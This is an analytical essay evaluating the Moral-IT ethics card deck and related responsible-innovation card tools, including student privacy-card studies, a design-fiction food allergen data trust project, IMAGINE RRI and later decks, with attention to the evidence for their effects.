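Urquhart and Craigon describe the deck as a design probe, an object researchers give people to draw out their thinking about a particular question. The workshops succeeded by that standard, since the groups had detailed discussions of difficult problems in their own technologies. Researchers don't need a comparison group for a probe, because its purpose is to find out how people think.

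Urquhart and Craigon's broader claims do need a comparison group. All five groups had the cards, the board and the deck's makers in the room for about two and a half hours. Twenty people who spent that long discussing the ethics of their work with two interested researchers, but without the cards or board, might have raised many of the same points. Urquhart and Craigon accept that groups working without a facilitator would need written rules, and they left testing such rules to later work.

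Urquhart and Craigon gave participants questionnaires before and after the workshops, but the paper doesn't report the answers or whether any group later changed its product. The most positive comment it quotes is a prediction by a participant who had just tried the cards once. This participant had long experience in software and was used to dealing after the fact with the issues the cards raise. Imagining a development team bringing out the cards before starting on a system, the participant said, "I can just see how great it is."

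Urquhart and Craigon write that future work will use the deck throughout a technology's development and so "confirm" it as a tool for ethics by design. They also suggest using it to review finished prototypes and learn from their ethical successes and failures. The word "confirm" suggests more certainty than the workshop findings justified, but the plan is sensible because a longer project would show what teams do after the session ends.

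### The privacy cards in student projects

The most detailed independent measurements come from a study of the 2015 privacy cards, not the Moral-IT deck. For *Promoting Privacy Considerations in Real-World Projects in Capstone Courses with Ideation Cards* (2021), researchers rewrote the privacy cards around American privacy principles and tried them at the University of California, Irvine. Over three academic years, 106 students in 24 teams worked on real software for outside sponsors such as companies and public bodies, whereas the 2015 trial had used invented systems.

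Each team drew a user card, a constraint card and two regulation cards, and could skip any that did not fit. The team discussed each card for about five minutes, then the whole set for ten. The researchers coded 636 passages about the regulation cards by the kind of thinking involved, from working out what an idea means up to drawing a general lesson from it.

In the largest share of passages, 41.4 per cent, students were working out what the cards meant, for example by asking each other questions. Only 5 per cent reached the highest level. In 91 passages a student suggested something new without a concrete plan, and in 11, or 1.7 per cent of the total, a team adopted an idea with a plan to carry it out. One team decided to encrypt the data in a scheduling system for healthcare providers. More typically, a team that drew the card on data breaches said it could email its users and went no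 further.

The cards made some students think again. A team building a camera system for parking spaces said it collected no personal data, until one member pointed out that the camera would capture number plates and faces. Other teams decided that privacy was someone else's job. Those that got their data from Google or social media tended to assume the original company had dealt with consent, and those building one part of a sponsor's larger product often felt they had no say.

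Students also relied on the practices of well-known companies. When one team discussed explicit consent, it thought of the terms people accept when they sign up for a service, even though a member noted that nobody reads Facebook's. Urquhart and Craigon call such practices inappropriate anchors, and in this case a card led the students directly to one.

The first year's sessions took place two weeks before the teams had to stop changing their code, which most students said was too late. The researchers then moved the sessions to the start of the project, and later students found the timing useful. This fits Urquhart and Craigon's advice to use the cards early, although the evidence is the students' opinions.

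The study shares some weaknesses with the Moral-IT workshops. It had no comparison group, and the researchers could not check whether any team carried out its ideas because the sponsors needed confidentiality. The researchers acknowledge that short time limits may have kept the discussion shallow.

The results of the student sessions can't be assumed to hold for the Moral-IT deck, because the students were beginners, had less time, and had no impact assessment board. Most of the students stopped at a question, and the board's rows for safeguards and obstacles are meant to move a group from a question towards a plan. Urquhart and Craigon's published list of cards doesn't show whether the board achieves this. The list has two safeguard cards for the mixed reality group and none for the transport pair, and it leaves out the text of the handwritten safeguards on the second Internet of Things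 board. Urquhart and Craigon could code their own transcripts in the same way as the student sessions, and count how many of the five groups' ideas came with a plan.

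## The food data project and the place of the cards in responsible innovation

The best documented later use of the Moral-IT deck was to assess an allergen-tracking system that had not been built. *Ethics by design* (Craigon, Sacks and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers from food science, agriculture, chemistry, computing, design and ethics imagined the system and made objects as if from a world in which it existed. They then asked outsiders to assess those objects with the cards.

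The group first met in February 2020 to discuss the ethics of sharing data across the food industry, including the unintended effects of AI. Members found that their disciplines understood ethical terms differently, so they settled on a concrete example. In their scenario, companies along the supply chain would send data about allergens such as nuts and gluten to a data trust, an organisation that protects private data while letting others use it. AI would help share the data, and an app could warn shoppers. A mistake could kill somebody, and the system might hold information about individuals' health.

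The group examined this scenario through design fiction, which means making objects from an imagined future so that people can discuss a technology that does not yet exist. Members first imagined the future separately. They then combined their ideas in a workshop and drew a map of the organisations involved and the data passing between them. They proposed seven objects and, in teams of two, made four:

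- minutes of a council meeting at the "Food Data Foundation", including an ethical review of a new app;
- screens from ALLERT, an app for scanning food, recording sensitivity to 14 allergens and reporting mistakes;
- a three-minute clip from a documentary about a false allergen alert and the people it affected;
- food packaging with a small screen, which updated over the internet to show allergen warnings, recalls and details of manufacture.

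### What the outsiders chose

The assessment took place online because of the pandemic. Lancaster University's *The ethics of digital technology in the food sector* describes the participants as experts in food and technology. They watched videos and looked at images of the objects, then worked in groups to pick cards for the data trust's benefits as well as its harms. This changed the method, because the original board starts from a main risk and has no place for benefits. Across the four objects, the groups picked 20 different cards.

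| Benefits only | Both | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | Power asymmetry | Fairness and justice |
| Wellbeing | Participation | Overt bias and prejudice |
| Consumer protection | User empowerment and negotiability | Liability |
| Duty of care | Trust | Trustworthiness |
| Due process | Meaningful transparency | Taking responsibilities |
| Privacy ace (a time a new technology amazed you) | Legibility and comprehension | Special categories of data |
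| | Accessibility | Resilience and low redundancy |

The safety benefits are obvious, because an up-to-date warning could keep somebody from eating the wrong thing. Many of the harms concerned what happens when the system is wrong. Participants worried that people would blame a business for an error that was not its fault, as in the documentary.

Power asymmetry was one of the contested cards. Participants thought more open data could help people challenge imbalances in the food system or make them worse, depending on how the data system was designed. To take an invented example, a small supplier could use shared records to contest a supermarket's complaint, while the supermarket, with more analysts, could use the same records to push down the supplier's price. Trust could likewise do harm as well as good, because people who trust the system too much may stop checking for themselves.

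The pooled list doesn't show why a card ended up in the middle column. People may have disagreed, one group may have seen both sides, or two groups may have had different objects in mind. Craigon and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how often participants chose each card, and they offer the list only as an indication of what the groups discussed.

Even so, it differs from the boards in the 2021 paper by including the cards on power asymmetry, fairness and justice, and participation, none of which appeared on those boards. One likely reason is that the fictions showed a whole industry, with large and small companies and consumers who wanted different things. Another is that the assessors were judging somebody else's system. Both changed at once, so the case doesn't show how much each contributed.

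### What the objects added

As soon as they saw the packaging, participants raised concerns about the power its screens would use and the waste from putting a screen in every packet. The label was supposed to tell shoppers about carbon footprints, among other things, but it would also have increased them. Craigon and colleagues argue that an abstract discussion of sustainability would not have revealed this trade-off. In their conclusion they say more cautiously that such problems would have been "less apparent". This claim is easier to defend because no group discussed the data trust without the objects.

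The cards seem to have had little to do with this discovery. Neither of the environmental cards is in the pooled list, just as neither was on the 2021 boards, although participants picked nine of the twelve titled cards in the ethics suit. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *MoralIT*, the page for the project that produced the deck, had listed electronic waste among the harms the project team hoped designers would address. In the food workshop, the subject came up because of a screen on a ready meal.

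The makers had also deliberately built some ethical problems into the objects. Participants who watched a film about a false alert and then worried about unfair blame were finding a problem the makers had put there. The energy use of the packaging is better evidence for the method, because it seems to have been an unplanned side effect.

The objects did not show what the AI was doing. Craigon and colleagues regard this as a strength, since people usually experience the consequences of AI without seeing how it works. They admit that connecting the findings to steps in developing AI "may therefore be difficult", but judge that showing AI's hidden role outweighs this difficulty.

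That judgement is reasonable for a public discussion but much less so for a developer. In the documentary, the false alert comes from inaccurate data, which could mean a mistyped ingredient list, a faulty sensor or a bad prediction, and each would need a different fix. A fifth object, such as an engineer's report on the alert, might have given developers useful detail without changing the consumer's view.

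### Anticipate, reflect, engage, act

Craigon and colleagues interpret the project through the AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage and act), a version of responsible research and innovation (RRI) used by EPSRC, the UK's funder of engineering and physical sciences research. The four activities overlap in practice, and a team need not do them in order. EPSRC adapted them from a 2013 framework by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, which consisted of anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

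In this case, the group did most of its anticipating through the fictions. It had already imagined a false alert, a recall and a governing council before anybody picked a card. Outsiders could then use the cards to look for consequences that the makers had missed. In the 2021 workshops, participants had to anticipate consequences using the cards and the board, with only a sticky note describing the technology.

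The deck works best for prompting reflection. In the food workshop, its questions led participants to see that more trust is not always good. But reflection in RRI also covers a team's own purposes and working conditions, while most Moral-IT questions are about "your technology".

Developers in the 2021 workshops mostly assessed their own systems, so they engaged little with anyone outside the workshops. The food project did better by inviting outsiders, though the organisers chose to do this and the cards played no part in the decision. Craigon and colleagues say their approach included "a wide range of voices", but the range was narrower than that if all the participants were experts in food and technology, as Lancaster University's description suggests. Craigon and colleagues don't say whether any participant had a food allergy.

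Action is the weakest of the four. Urquhart and Craigon write that the cards and board support RRI partly by "mandating action", because technologists have to come up with responses and plans. "Mandating" is too strong, since a group can fill in the whole board and then do nothing. The food project produced only what Craigon and colleagues call a "foundation for potential action".

The project added to work funded by the Food Standards Agency, in which the University of Lincoln was leading the design of a real framework for a food data trust, so the project team could pass its findings to the framework's designers. Craigon and colleagues don't report that the framework changed as a result. *Considering the ethical implications of digital collaboration in the Food Sector* (Jacobs, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the project, ends with recommendations about working on projects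 in this area.

Participants suggested that designers could use the lessons to make an improved version. This would have been easy to try because the technology was fictional. The group could have replaced the screen with a printed code that shoppers scan, then held a second card session to see which problems went away and which new ones appeared.

*Trade-off hacking* describes DRG4FOOD, a European project that has given €1.9 million to eight consortia developing data-driven food applications. These funded pilots would be a harder test of the cards, because assessors would be talking to developers who could change their applications.

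### Cards about the researcher's own job

Some of the ideas behind the Moral-IT deck came from IMAGINE RRI, a card method for life scientists that Ulrike Felt, Maximilian Fochler and Lisa Sigl of the University of Vienna published in 2018. IMAGINE RRI covers how researchers work and what their institutions reward.

A session takes about three hours and works best with five to eight people. In the first round, each participant reads twelve statements about what a responsible researcher is or does, and picks the one they most agree with and the one they most disagree with. Some statements play down a researcher's duties to society, so sceptics also have a card to choose. In the second round, participants pick two of fifteen cartoons about situations such as handling data or images. The third round has thirteen cards, written as quotations from researchers, about conditions such as career pressure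 and temporary contracts.

One group disagreed about the contracts. A participant said that somebody whose four years had run out without clear results might be tempted to cheat. A group leader replied that a deadline makes people do their best now instead of when it suits them. They did not settle the disagreement, which was about how an employer's decisions affect honesty in research. A card about "your technology" would be unlikely to bring up that subject.

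The two methods also give people different chances to speak. In IMAGINE RRI, everyone has a full set of cards and explains their choices before the general debate starts, so a junior researcher is guaranteed a turn. The insurance group in the 2021 workshops shared one pack and negotiated. Felt and her colleagues report that the IMAGINE RRI format strongly reduced the effects of hierarchy in the eleven sessions they had held, but they offer their transcripts as illustrations, not as a test of effectiveness.

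They also accept that any effect after the session will be limited and uncertain. IMAGINE RRI has nothing like the Moral-IT board's row for safeguards, so it doesn't produce a plan for a product. It is better at bringing out reasons a plan might fail, and a project team could sensibly use both.

### A bureaucracy of virtue

Felt and her colleagues worried that RRI could turn into a "new bureaucracy of virtue", in which researchers fill in extra forms and tick boxes to show they are responsible. Urquhart and Craigon cite this worry and reply that a quick and flexible tool can become part of daily work without stopping technologists from "getting on" with research and development.

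The reply addresses the time that ethics takes, but it does less to prevent an empty ritual. A team can still hold one quick session, photograph the board and file the picture, and open questions make this only a little harder.

Not everyone at Nottingham found the Moral-IT deck especially light. Craigon helped to write *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* (Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a companion deck meant to be more "lightweight" than Moral-IT. Craigon and his co-authors found that existing card tools for researchers often took one or two hours or more, and they wanted an activity of 20 to 60 minutes.

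Portillo and colleagues warn that using their cards does not mean a team can consider responsible innovation "done". In one of their first twelve sessions, doctoral students in computer science used the deck to prepare an action plan that their project proposals had to include. A compulsory plan like this can become a formality. Many of the students reportedly thought of things they had not considered before, but the paper doesn't cover whether they carried out their plans.

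### Who can act on the answers

A team can take every question seriously and still lack the authority to act on its answers. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people working on AI in companies. They found that awareness of ethical problems had grown and that companies had created more specialist jobs and adopted more tools, but that support from employers remained uneven.

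In finance, healthcare and human resources, for example, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or people with the right expertise. A team in such a company could choose the fairness and justice card, agree on a test and then find that nobody knew how to run it. Some companies made good documentation part of how they judged employees' performance. This incentive, which a deck of cards can't supply, helped to keep people working on documentation even though it was laborious.

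*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) is more pessimistic and reports that industry practitioners seldom use AI ethics toolkits. The two accounts are compatible if use has risen from a low level. Deng and colleagues also count internal policies and companies' own software, which employees are more likely to come across at work than a card deck from a university website.

A related paper, *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025), discusses criticism of "toolkitification", the habit of turning design methods and ethics into kits. It endorses earlier researchers' advice that toolkits should reject box-ticking and pay attention to power when they involve people in design. The Moral-IT deck follows some of this advice, with its open questions and its card on power asymmetry, but none of its card titles is about who in a company can delay a launch.

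This matters for the people in the session as well as for the product. In *Moral Stress in Technical Practice*, Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2024) found that moral awareness is necessary for ethical technical work but also causes practitioners moral stress, roughly the strain of recognising an obligation and doubting that they can meet it. In *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025), they note that little is known about the effects of the toolkits, checklists and workshops now on offer. If they are right about stress, a good card session could leave employees worse off when nobody senior to them will listen.

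One remedy is to invite a manager who controls the budget, but junior staff might then say less, which would undo one of the main benefits that Urquhart and Craigon claim for the cards. It might work better if the manager stayed away but promised beforehand to respond in writing to each proposed safeguard. None of the toolkit research described here tested this arrangement or the Moral-IT deck.

### The decks since 2021

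The Nottingham website Cards for Responsibility opened on 3 February 2025 with a note that it was a work in progress. Besides the Moral-IT deck, it offers the companion deck on responsible innovation and a deck on equality, diversity and inclusion, with questions about whom research might include or exclude. It also lists decks on research ethics, policy campaigns and public views of robots, but these were not yet available there.

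Urquhart and Craigon have adapted the Moral-IT deck for online use. Teams can copy a version on Miro, a shared online whiteboard, or browse the cards on a phone. The instructions now mention benefits as well as harms, as in the food project. The website lists training for researchers and doctoral students, reflection on current projects and planning of research proposals as example uses, but doesn't give the number of people who have used the cards in these ways. An early handout from Horizon Digital Economy Research asked users to write in and say who they were and how they used the cards, but no published summary of the replies has been found.

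The responsible innovation deck has sixteen cards that combine the four AREA activities with four subjects (purpose, product, people and process), plus an introductory card for each activity. Each of the sixteen has questions on the top half and example actions on the bottom half. The example actions partly fix the weakness of the food project by giving suggestions to a group that doesn't know what to do next, though the group still needs permission and money.

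*Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards* (Portillo, 2024) reports that by October 2024 the team had distributed over 300 printed decks in five countries, and people had used them at more than 50 workshops, conferences and other events. The BBC had also drawn on the cards to develop its own toolkit. All 61 people who had answered a survey by then were positive about the cards, but people who disliked them may have been less likely to answer.

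Portillo also reports that sessions with the cards changed the course of some publicly funded projects. Such effects are missing from the Moral-IT studies, so it would be valuable to know which projects changed and how, but Portillo names none of them. Portillo also mentions that researchers used the cards in preparing successful grant proposals. This shows that the cards are useful to applicants, but it is little evidence of whether the research became more responsible.

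Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, has adopted the companion deck, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Responsible Research & Innovation*. The Valuing Voices project also recommends it on its resources page. The deck's licence may help its uptake, because anyone can adapt the deck, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The Moral-IT licence rules out commercial use.

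There is less evidence of outside use of the Moral-IT deck. UXP2 lists it for designers, but that doesn't show that designers use it. The Japanese version from Osaka University is the most substantial independent use found. The earlier data protection cards still have some influence. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of voice-controlled devices and older adults, cites the 2015 deck as a precedent for its own.

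### Recording which cards people use

The Nottingham researchers have a tool, now known as Cardographer, that could fill some of these gaps. A team that included Urquhart and Craigon built a prototype, described in *Card Mapper* (Darzentas, Velt and colleagues, 2019). A user photographs a finished layout and marks the cards in it, or scans it with a phone app that recognises them. The software then draws one map of which cards people use together and another of which designs share cards.

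The team tested it on a different deck, the 93 Mixed Reality Game Cards, with 113 designs that master's students had made over two years. The map showed at a glance which cards were popular and which nobody had used. The makers of the Moral-IT deck could use such a map to find out whether teams elsewhere also pass over the environmental cards.

A scan of the final layout doesn't show why people made their choices. Darzentas and colleagues concluded that they also needed to record notes, discarded cards and the different ways people interpret a card. Such a record of the food workshop would show whether anyone picked up the card on sustainability and e-waste and then put it back.
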